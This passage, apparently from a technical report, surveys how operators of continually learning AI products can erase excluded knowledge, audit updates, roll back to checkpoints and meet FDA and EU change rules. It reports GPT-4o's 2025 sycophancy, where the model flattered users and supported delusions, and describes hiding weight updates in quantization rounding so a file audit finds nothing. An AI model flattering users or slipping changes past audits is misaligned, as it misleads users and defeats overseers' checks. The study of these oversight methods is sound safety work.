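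Prompts are less suited to learning a complicated subject or skill. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models long documents on unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country, and asked them to apply it. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites earlier findings that performance levels off or falls as a prompt fills with examples, so an operator can't keep improving performance just by adding more.

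*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that rewrite a model's instructions with methods that train its weights, mostly on one 8-billion-parameter model. GEPA, which repeatedly revises the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, quickly improved the model's answers to financial questions. Almost all of that gain disappeared once GEPA had revised the prompt for biology. On facts that had changed in Wikipedia, GEPA did better than any method that trained the weights, but the model's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though no parameter had changed.

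The instructions also failed to capture weak patterns spread over many examples. In one task, the model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their share prices would rise. After learning from reports for 2015 to 2020, the versions with revised prompts got worse at predicting later years. One method that trained the weights while keeping each new version close to the last reached about 62% accuracy on those years. Share prices are very noisy, so this is only modest evidence. But much of a coding model's improvement probably comes from learning similar weak patterns across billions of tokens, which would be hard to write down as rules.

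Deleting saved text may also fail to remove the information it contains. The system that Tablan and colleagues used can merge similar notes and derive new ones from groups of old ones, so excluded knowledge might remain in a derived note after the original is deleted. Notes can also transfer knowledge between models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. If a narrow model shares a store of notes with a general one, the operator has to filter what the general model writes there and record which notes each new one was derived from.

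## Erasing unwanted knowledge on a schedule

If a product's weights keep changing, some excluded knowledge will probably get past its filters and update limits. The operator could remove it by deleting a dedicated module, if the knowledge was stored in one, or by restoring an older version of the model. Unlearning is for an operator who has no such module and wants to keep what the model has learned since the last audit.

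Most unlearning methods come from research on removing knowledge once. A system that keeps learning would need to apply them repeatedly, because each update can add unwanted knowledge or restore what an earlier round erased.

### The main methods

Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as retraining from the start without the unwanted text. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practical substitutes for retraining, most of which adjust the trained model.

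The simplest is gradient ascent, which has this objective on the unwanted text:

objective to minimize = average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Each step lowers the model's score for that token, and the force of the push is proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore weakest while the model knows the text well and strongest once it has forgotten it. The objective also has no minimum, because ln(p) keeps falling as p approaches zero, so the training never settles and can ruin the model. Developers usually add a second term to protect the knowledge they want to keep:

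objective = average of ln(p) on unwanted text + λ × loss on retained text

A larger λ gives the retained text more weight. Some versions replace the loss on retained text with KL divergence from the original model, much like the anchoring method for adapters.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer that the model should learn to disprefer. It compares the text's probability under the new model with its probability under the old one:

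objective to minimize = average of (2 ÷ β) × ln(1 + r^β), where r = new probability ÷ old probability

This objective can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 × r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

If β is 1, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less probable, and falls to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less probable. Training therefore slows down as the model forgets. SimNPO, a simpler variant, drops the comparison with the old model and uses the average log-probability per token, so that long and short passages count equally.

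RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. When the model reads unwanted text, RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction, while keeping the activations for retained text close to where they were. The later layers then receive little useful information about the unwanted subject, such as virology.

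Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, meaning that the knowledge may still be in the weights but the model no longer uses it. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, but the survey cites growing evidence that they often only suppress it too. The difference matters a great deal for a system that keeps training, because suppressed knowledge is easier to bring back.

### Knowing what to erase

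All these methods need examples of the text to erase, and usually examples of text to keep. NPO also needs a copy of the model from before the erasure.

In most research on repeated unlearning, each request comes with the examples to be erased. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blogging site whose users sometimes close their accounts and ask for their posts to be deleted, so its operator knows exactly which posts to erase. The operator of a narrow system gets no list of what to erase. If the operator had recognized the unwanted items in the update stream, the filter would have removed them before training.

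The operator can search old training batches again whenever the filter improves and erase what the new filter finds. Alternatively, the operator can use a fixed collection of text about the excluded domain, such as virology papers, in every round of unlearning. This doesn't require knowing what has leaked, but the collection covers only the topics its compilers thought of. Neither approach works well for knowledge that a model infers by combining permitted items, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified City 50337 as Paris. The conclusion appears nowhere in the stream, so the operator would have to guess it and write the examples.

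Topics at the border of the domain are also difficult to handle. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who made the BLUR benchmark, ask whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should still be able to say if Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon.

### What repetition does

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens when deletion requests arrive one after another, using a benchmark of 600 short invented texts containing personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content. A single removal by gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B. After 25 removals in sequence, the model had lost much of what it was supposed to keep.

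Gradient ascent without protection for retained text is the crudest method, and the number 25 isn't a general limit. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, still scored 0.68 on retained knowledge after 60 requests, where 1 means it matched a model that had never seen the erased texts, but it scored zero by request 180. Plain NPO did better than gradient ascent on Llama, but scored only 0.28 after 60 requests and 0.09 after 300.

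Wuerkaixi and colleagues separate two causes. The first is *accumulative decline*, in which every removal does some damage and the damage adds up. *Cascading degradation* occurs because requests tend to resemble each other, so erasing one partly erases the next. The later round still applies a full-strength update to text the model has already half forgotten, and the excess damages other knowledge.

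The researchers tested this with NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, while also training the model on text it was meant to retain. Over five rounds, the model's general score fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and 0.184. The successive rounds lowered the remaining score by 8%, 7%, 15%, 19% and 40%. The damage was smaller when the researchers erased each group of authors separately from the original model, to about the same degree.

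NPO's built-in brake may not prevent this. If the operator makes a new reference copy before each round, r resets to 1 and the weight returns to its full value, however much the model has already forgotten.

SimNPO's results also worsened quickly over repeated requests in a test by Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They used it to erase four batches of news articles in turn from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how well the model answered questions about articles it was meant to keep. The score fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth, an average loss of about 14% with each additional request.

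If every round removes the same share of a model's useful ability, the loss compounds:

share left after n rounds = (1 − loss per round)^n

| Loss per round | Share left after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 14% | 5% |

These figures could be too low for a real product if the loss per round grows, as it did in the TOFU test, or too high if ordinary training between rounds repairs some of the damage. An operator could also easily overlook a small loss. On a test of 1,000 questions where a model scores 60%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, while a loss of 1% would lower the score by 0.6 points. Comparing each version with the original model, as well as with the previous version, would make a slow decline easier to see.

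### Protecting the rest of the model

Researchers have proposed several ways to make repeated erasure less damaging. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called COP, which stops new erasures from disturbing earlier ones.

After each erasure, COP records the main directions in which the erased text's inputs to each layer vary, and stores a layer's directions as the columns of a matrix V. It then removes those directions from every later update to the layer's weights:

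projected gradient = gradient − gradient × V × Vᵀ

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the text erased so far has used only the first. The projection sets the first column of every later update to zero, so the layer's response to that text doesn't change. Further training can't restore the text, and it also can't erase it again, which would waste training and reduce useful abilities.

Belieni and colleagues erased five pairs of authors from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU. The next table shows the model's general score after the last erasure and the share of tokens (roughly, words) in the erased answers that it still got right. Before any erasure, these were 0.667 and 99%. The last method in the table trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

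| Method | General score | General score with COP | Erased answers still right | Still right with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.224 | 0.566 | 12% | 71% |
| NPO | 0.456 | 0.571 | 52% | 56% |
| SimNPO | 0.554 | 0.600 | 66% | 71% |
| "I don't know" | 0.056 | 0.477 | 55% | 67% |

COP preserved more general ability in every case. With NPO and SimNPO, it reduced forgetting by a fairly small amount. The gradient-ascent comparison is harder to interpret because the version without COP forgot nearly everything, including the authors.

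With each erasure request, COP leaves fewer directions in which training can change a layer. In these tests, each request could reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so after 16 requests training might no longer be able to change a layer with 4,096 inputs. Reserving fewer directions would postpone this but protect earlier erasures less well. Belieni and colleagues ran each test once, with five requests, and didn't test whether further training would restore the erased knowledge.

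Other methods limit each erasure to part of the network. ALKN, by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, first trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted text better, then moves the original in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − λ × (copy's parameters − old parameters)

While training the copy, ALKN updates parameters whose change should do little harm to performance on retained text, with priority for those that earlier rounds didn't change. It also makes weaker updates for text the model has partly forgotten. In the researchers' own five-round test, the general score fell from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN, compared with 0.184 with NPO.

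Others have had mixed results with ALKN. When Belieni and colleagues tried it on their 3-billion-parameter model, the general score fell to 0.04. Xu and colleagues found it still worked moderately well after 300 requests, with a retained-knowledge score of 0.62 on Llama-3-8B. The two teams used different models and settings, and each reported that its own method gave the best overall balance. An operator would have to test these methods on the actual product before relying on them.

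Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, scored 0.71 in the same test. It updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for each request, skips text that repeats earlier requests, and chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method depending on how strongly the model responds to the text. When the researchers removed the layer selection, the score fell to 0.48. When they removed the choice between unlearning methods, it fell to 0.07, so that choice mattered more than restricting the update to a few layers.

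Tang and Khanna tried to separate unwanted from retained knowledge inside the model. Their *contrastive* method adds a term to the objective that pulls different versions of the same unwanted text together in the model's internal activity and pushes them away from retained text. This should make later erasures less likely to damage retained knowledge. Combined with SimNPO, the method almost stopped the loss of retained knowledge over the four batches of news articles, but it made the erasure less effective.

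| Request | Retained knowledge, SimNPO | Retained knowledge, with contrastive term | Forgetting, SimNPO | Forgetting, with contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.410 | 1.000 | 0.604 |

After the fourth request, the two methods had similar combined scores for forgetting and retention, 0.46 for SimNPO and 0.49 with the contrastive term. Weakening the term to get a compromise gave a much worse result, with retained knowledge falling to 0.061.

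In these tests, the model has to forget something new at each request and does no other learning in between. The operator of a narrow coding assistant would instead erase the same subject every time, because the updates since the last round might have brought it back. Some of the protections could then get in the way. COP blocks changes along the directions of earlier erasures, so if virology returned along those directions, the next round couldn't remove it. ALKN slows down changes to parameters that it altered in earlier rounds. FIT might skip the virology collection as a repeat, although it has a second check that can keep repeated text if it still affects the model's loss. An operator could also apply COP's projection to the ordinary updates between erasures. This might stop the subject from returning along the earlier directions, but it would leave the product less room to learn anything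 else.

### Harmless updates that bring knowledge back

In one of the BLUR tests of training on harmless data, Hu and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model, then measured how much its answers overlapped with the original model's. The overlap was 8% after unlearning. It rose to 26% after further training on closely related text, 17% after general college biology, and 15% after "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. In tests on knowledge about famous people, however, training on the filler slightly reduced the overlap.

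These results suggest that an operator should worry most about updates on related subjects, but in February *Rethinking Benign Relearning* challenged that conclusion. The BLUR tests trained the model for one pass over each text collection, so larger collections meant more training steps. When the later study used the same number of steps for every collection and took the best recovery at any point in training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.

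The study then compared shared subject matter with shared sentence structure. It used TOFU again and erased everything about ten invented authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and birth date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

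After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though those questions contained the erased names, while training on the questions about other authors brought the names back within a few steps. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the repeated wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and had affected the names much less, so the names returned once the model relearned the wording.

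A topic filter on the update stream would not stop this kind of recovery, because nothing in the new text concerns the erased subject. Product data is also repetitive in structure. A coding assistant might answer thousands of questions that begin "What is the correct way to…", and a user could ask about a virus in the same form.

The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the unwanted text in many ways before erasing it, so that the model can't satisfy the unlearning objective by suppressing one pattern. With paraphrased questions and 50 steps of unlearning, the names did not return during the retraining test. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget. But the researchers knew what form the retraining questions would take, whereas an operator would have to prepare for whatever forms future users choose.

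Each update to a continually learning product also serves as the training step of a relearning test. This training continues for much longer than in most experiments, which often stop after a few dozen or a few hundred steps. To complete the test, the operator only has to ask the updated model questions about the erased knowledge. It would be safer to do this before release, by applying the next update to a private copy of the erased model and testing that copy.

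Freezing the erased model and training only an adapter might not prevent relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that training a LoRA adapter restored erased names faster and more fully than training all the parameters.

### Holes in neighbouring knowledge

Erasing unwanted knowledge can also damage harmless knowledge that the operator's usual tests don't cover. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for questions that a model could answer well before unlearning but not afterwards. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Answers that scored 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, counted as very poor.

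The researchers wrote one set of questions from keywords in the unwanted text. If the text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They removed invalid questions and any that the unwanted text could help answer. After unlearning with gradient ascent and a KL penalty, the model gave very poor answers to 75.2% of the remaining 161 questions. The share was 31.7% for NPO on the same questions and 45.7% for RMU on a separate set of 105 biology questions. The original models answered none of these questions very poorly.

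Ko and colleagues didn't choose these questions for their difficulty, so the percentages give a reasonable idea of the damage close to the erased subject. But the erasures were quite strong. For gradient ascent and NPO, the researchers kept training until the model produced no harmful answers.

The RMU model gave very poor answers to 98.7% of a second set of questions, which covered a wider range of subjects. Ko and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions, rewarding it when the RMU model answered badly. They kept only the questions that earned the highest reward, which required a valid question and a gibberish answer. They then removed overlaps and near-duplicates. This left 75 questions, and the RMU model failed 74 of them.

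The 98.7% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers selected the questions, and doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get gibberish. It does show that an automated search can find many such failures, and that unlearning causes them, since the original model answered all 75 questions reasonably well. Standard tests gave little sign of the problem, with the RMU model's MMLU score falling only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

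BLUR includes another test that could catch this kind of damage. Hu and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced a wrong answer with a term from the erased subject. An algebra question might list "Mpro", a viral protein, as a choice. This should make the question easier, if anything, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. Models that had unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO were hardly affected. A coding assistant treated with RMU might likewise fail on an ordinary program because a variable is named after a virus.

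The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues retrained one unlearned model on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with ordinary training and 90% with a KL penalty. They also added the failed questions to the retained text and ran the unlearning again. Over three rounds, the share of very poor answers near the erased subject went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. A new search after each round still found many failures. If scheduled erasures behave similarly, customers might find that the system fails on different harmless questions after each one.

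### How often to erase

Erasing more often shortens the time that unwanted knowledge stays in use, but it adds damage. The next table combines two earlier illustrations, a loss of 3% per round and a filter that lets through 200,000 unwanted tokens a day. It assumes that ordinary training repairs none of the damage and that each erasure removes all the unwanted knowledge.

| Interval | Useful ability left after a year | Unwanted tokens learned between erasures |
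|---|---|---|
| One week | 21% | 1.4 million |
| One month | 69% | 6 million |
| Three months | 89% | 18 million |
| One year | 97% | 73 million |

On these assumptions, weekly erasure would ruin the product within a year. Whether a longer interval is safe depends on how much the model learns from scattered unwanted text. The earlier retraining experiments on filtered models suggest that this stream could restore knowledge of the excluded domain in half a day or take more than four years. Even weekly erasure would be far too late in the first case, while a yearly round would be more than enough in the second.

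No study in this area has directly varied the interval between erasures. Xu and colleagues found that one removal did little harm but 25 in a row did a lot, which favours fewer rounds. But their model had no ordinary training between removals, which might have repaired the damage or restored the erased knowledge. If harmless updates can revive erased knowledge within a few hundred steps, a monthly erasure might protect the product only through the next update or two.

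Erasing on a fixed schedule therefore seems less useful than erasing when tests show a need. The operator could test each new version on the excluded domain, repeat the recovery test at longer intervals, and erase only when either result crosses a limit set in advance. This would avoid unnecessary rounds and show how long each erasure lasts. If the results cross the limit again after almost every update, the operator has good reason to stop relying on erasure.

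The operator could also avoid most of the compounding by never training the erased model further. One copy would keep learning from the stream without any erasure. Before each release, the operator would duplicate that copy, erase the excluded domain from the duplicate, and give users only the erased version. Each released model would then have gone through only one erasure, and it would receive no later updates that could restore the erased knowledge.

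This arrangement has drawbacks. The training copy would accumulate all the unwanted knowledge that leaked in, so each erasure would probably have more to remove. Like a quarantine module, the copy would also need guarding against theft. Every release would need an erasure and a new set of tests, which would be hard to fit into Composer's five-hour cycle. Users would also be reacting to a different model from the one in training, a mismatch that Cursor tries to avoid.

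## Returning to an audited version, and declaring changes in advance

An operator who can't cleanly erase unwanted knowledge from a model can restore a checkpoint saved before the model learned it. This leaves no suppressed traces of the knowledge in the weights and doesn't damage what the model knows about related subjects, because the operator loads saved weights instead of computing new ones. But the operator has to notice the problem and have a suitable checkpoint.

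### What a checkpoint restores

Loading a checkpoint restores the weights exactly but doesn't change the rest of the product, and several other parts can still hold the unwanted knowledge.

Restoring earlier weights doesn't clear any notes the assistant keeps on its users or any database it searches, so the restored model can still read a virology paper that someone saved there last week. If the operator resumes training on the same data, the model will learn much the same things again, so someone first has to find the unwanted items with a better filter than the one that missed them. The operator also can't take back copies of the later weights that the developer has published or that customers run on their own machines.

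A checkpoint is therefore only part of what an operator should save. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) define a version of a system as everything that can change its decisions, including the model, prompts, tools, code and decision thresholds. They also freeze the system's memory while a version is in use. An operator who saved versions in this sense could restore the notes and databases along with the weights.

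### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported.

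By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, so going back undid one update. Composer's loop could have produced 24 updates in the roughly five days that the episode lasted.

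Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and an A/B test on a small number of real users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

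The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A narrow system could fail in a similar way if its operator tested each change separately but never together. OpenAI also noted that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, so part of a problem can lie outside the weights.

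GPT-4o's behaviour was at fault, but the model hadn't learned a new field, so the case is not an example of lost narrowness. It does show that a bad update can be hard to detect. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, yet OpenAI needed three days and a large number of users to recognize it. If a coding assistant picked up virology, programmers would have no reason to complain, and an A/B test on coding would probably show nothing. The new knowledge could go unnoticed for months unless the operator tested for virology directly.

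### What late detection costs

Going back means losing every update since the version the operator restores. If an unwanted change enters just after that version, the loss is:

updates lost = time until detection ÷ time between updates

With an update every five hours and ten days until detection, the operator loses 240 ÷ 5 = 48 updates.

More frequent audits reduce this loss, but each one takes time. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a leak, an audit always finds the leak, and training stops for 24 hours during the audit. If a batch of updates fails, the operator discards the whole batch. With n updates between audits, the average number of updates that survive is:

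updates kept per day = 24 × n × 0.99^n ÷ (5n + 24)

| Updates between audits | Training time between audits | Chance that the batch passes | Updates kept per day | Longest time a leak stays in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 99% | 0.8 | 1 day |
| 5 | 25 hours | 95% | 2.3 | 1.8 days |
| 20 | 4.2 days | 82% | 3.2 | 5 days |
| 48 | 10 days | 62% | 2.7 | 10.8 days |
| 144 | 30 days | 24% | 1.1 | 30.8 days |

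Without any audits, the product would gain 4.8 updates a day. Auditing every update leaves little time for training, while with monthly audits, rollbacks discard most of the training. The product learns fastest with an audit about every 20 updates. If the chance of a leak per update were 0.1% instead, the best interval would be about 67 updates, or two weeks of training. That interval is best for the product's learning speed, but it would let a leak stay in use for about two weeks, which may be far too long if the excluded domain is dangerous.

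The operator could save part of a failed batch by keeping every checkpoint. If version 48 fails, the operator tests version 24, then version 12 or 36, halving the range each time. Six tests are enough to find the first bad version, and the operator can keep all the updates before it. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so 48 copies would need about 96 terabytes.

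That search assumes the knowledge arrived in one update. If it built up gradually, there may be no clear first bad version. An audit could also miss a small leak and approve the version that contains it. The operator would then treat that version as safe and return to it after a later failure.

### Comparing with the original as well

Suppose an audit fails any version that scores more than two points above the last audited version on the excluded domain. A model that gains one point between audits will pass every time, and after 20 audits it will be 20 points above where it started. *HERD* (Sun, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) measured a similar problem in October. The HERD system teaches a model a series of tasks while limiting how far it drifts from both the previous checkpoint and the original model.

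HERD measures drift with KL divergence, the same measure of changed probabilities that Usama and Qadir used for anchoring. It compares the first few tokens of the models' answers to several groups of questions and uses the result from the group with the most drift. When the drift from either reference exceeds 0.05, training puts more weight on staying close to that reference.

The experiments took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model through 25 tasks. With both limits in place, the final drifts were 0.021 and 0.041, and the model's final score on school mathematics was 82.3%. When the researchers removed the comparison with the original model but kept the limit on each step, the drift from the original grew from 0.104 after four tasks to 0.212 after 25. The mathematics score fell from 88.5% to 39.5%.

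Small updates can add up faster than an operator might expect, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a change's size when the change is small. Suppose 20 updates each produce a divergence of 0.0005. If they all move the model in the same direction, the total change is 20 times as large as one update, and the divergence is 400 times as large, or 0.2. If their directions are unrelated, the total divergence is only about 0.01. Updates from the same product and kind of users may well move the model in similar directions.

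Comparing only with the original isn't enough either, because staying close to the original doesn't preserve what the model learned later. When the researchers removed the limit on drift from the previous checkpoint, the average performance lost on a new task between learning it and the end of the series rose from 1 to 3 percentage points.

The limits did little to slow learning. HERD's average score on each task just after training was 71.3%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary adapter trained through the same series. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers tested one model on one series of tasks, with only one run of each version that had a limit removed.

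For a narrow system, the natural reference version is the last one that passed a full audit, including the recovery test. The operator would want the model to change from that version in the retained domain but not in the excluded one. A single limit on total drift can't enforce that difference, so the excluded domain needs its own limit. It would be safer to use that limit only in testing, not in training, because training the model to match the reference version in the excluded domain could hide what it had learned.

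HERD also shows why restoring the weights may not be enough. It keeps written instructions, called skills, between tasks and uses them to train the next version of the model, though users receive only the weights. An operator who restored an old checkpoint but kept the newer skills could train the removed material back into the model.

### Passing by luck

Any audit based on a sample of questions will sometimes pass a version that should fail. If each bad version has probability η of passing and a developer proposes G of them, the chance that at least one gets through is:

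1 − (1 − η)^G

If 48 bad versions went through an audit that passes each bad version with probability η = 5%, the chance that at least one passed would be 91%. The certificates for declared regions have the same weakness, since each one limits the chance of error for only a single update.

Sun, Zeng and Wang propose a way to limit the risk over a system's whole lifetime. They studied AI analysts, systems that examine data and reach a yes-or-no decision. One analyst decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body like a reference product, and the other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. They wanted false positives, such as launching a feature that doesn't work, to occur in at most 5% of cases where the right answer was no.

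Their method, *continual validation*, freezes each proposed version and then simulates new datasets for which the right answer is no. It counts the false positives and calculates an upper limit on the true rate. The version goes into use only if that limit is no higher than 4.52%, slightly below the target. The allowed chance of a mistaken approval shrinks with every proposal:

allowed chance for proposal r = 0.004 × 6 ÷ (π² × r²)

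The first proposal is allowed a 0.24% risk, the second 0.06%, and the 48th about one in a million. These risks never add up to more than 0.4%, however many proposals follow. The researchers reserve another 0.1% for errors in checking the standard analysis they use for comparison, so the total lifetime risk is 0.5%.

This strictness requires less extra computation than one might expect. By the researchers' formula, the number of simulated datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the proposal number. At Composer's pace, the system would reach proposal 1,752 after a year, and checking that proposal would take roughly three times as many datasets as checking the first.

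The new data matter as much as the shrinking allowance. A developer who sees the results of a fixed test can, even by accident, produce a version that does well only on that test. In the extreme case, a version could copy the correct decisions for every stored dataset and answer yes to everything else. Continual validation avoids this by testing each version on data that nobody had seen when the version was frozen. It also compares every version with the same standard analysis instead of with the previous version, so small differences can't build up.

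In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to each analyst, one at a time, in each of 20 runs. Without checks, the worst versions in use had false-positive rates of 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the shopping analyst. With continual validation, the highest rates were 4.5% and 4.4%. The analysts still improved, reaching 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with perfect approval decisions.

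In one run, Claude proposed letting the shopping analyst check its data every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. The validator rejected the change. Claude then proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong, and the final version stayed within the limit.

A fixed set of simulated studies was less reliable. It let through versions above the 5% target in a fifth of the drug analyst's runs, but in none of the shopping analyst's.

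The mathematical guarantee covers only the situations the researchers simulated. The drug analyst's error rate exceeded 5% in at most 24 of 690 other situations, and the highest rate was 5.8%.

An operator could adapt the method to narrowness, since it works for any risk with a valid upper limit. The risk could be the share of questions on the excluded domain that the model answers correctly. But the operator would need new questions for every audit, and writing good virology questions is much harder than simulating a drug study. The recovery test would be harder still to use this way, because each measurement requires a separate training run. It might be more realistic to test with questions after every update and run the recovery test only on versions that might become the next reference.

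### Updating a model without changing its file

Auditors often identify a model by its exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to teach a released model new facts without changing that file.

The method relies on rounding. To save memory, developers often store each weight as a 4-bit code, which can take only 16 values, along with a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the permitted values near one weight are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so a weight of 0.23 has the same code as a weight of 0.20. Liu and colleagues put the new knowledge into this unused space:

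weight in use = stored weight + room × tanh(trained value)

The room is the distance from the stored weight to the nearer edge of its interval, less a small safety margin. In the example, it is just under 0.05. Tanh is always between −1 and 1, so training can't push a weight out of its interval, and rounding the updated weights gives back the released codes. The update is stored in a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

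A lot of knowledge fits into this space. Liu and colleagues taught 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. The updated models also correctly answered 78–88% of the questions about obscure subjects that the released models had got wrong. If the facts had been about virology, the file would have stayed the same, and a check of its codes would have found nothing wrong.

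The original audit therefore doesn't describe the updated model, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does. In one series of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, the score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them in the first update. In another experiment, a failed update ruined a model's predictions even though every weight stayed within its interval. The method preserves the reference version, but the operator still has to audit the model that users get.

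Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary adapter in a separate file also leaves the released weights unchanged. Their method adds a limit on how far each weight can move. When they forced finished adapter updates to fit within those limits, forgetting decreased in all 16 runs where training had succeeded.

The space also runs out. In the smaller models, each update typically left 78–85% of the space that remained before it. An operator can restore the space by rounding the updated weights to a new set of codes, but that creates a new file. Liu and colleagues suggest treating the removable updates as minor versions and each new file as a major version. This would be a convenient schedule for full audits, provided the operator also tests the minor versions for excluded knowledge. Even with new files along the way, the 8-billion-parameter model learned less from later updates, with its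 score on new material falling from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the sixth.

### Declaring changes in advance

Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. If every retraining required one, a continually learning system could hardly stay on the market. American rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act both avoid this problem by letting a developer describe future changes before the first approval.

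In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in final form in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
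- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might declare that it will retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if accuracy stays above a stated level. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes can still require a new application.

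The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that complies with the law. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Its worked examples describe general types of device, such as software for skin lesions or ventilator settings.

In Europe, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that, for systems that keep learning after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the change must also have been assessed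 at that point.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, kept this exception. It replaces a different paragraph of Article 43 and does not change the one on learning systems (Council of the European Union, 2026). It also postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

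It is still unclear how much a provider can declare in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, concludes that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. In June the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to distinguish a routine update from a substantial modification. Providers have an incentive to declare a wide range of changes at the start, since this could spare them later assessments. A declaration wide enough to cover any retraining on user data would do little to keep a system narrow.

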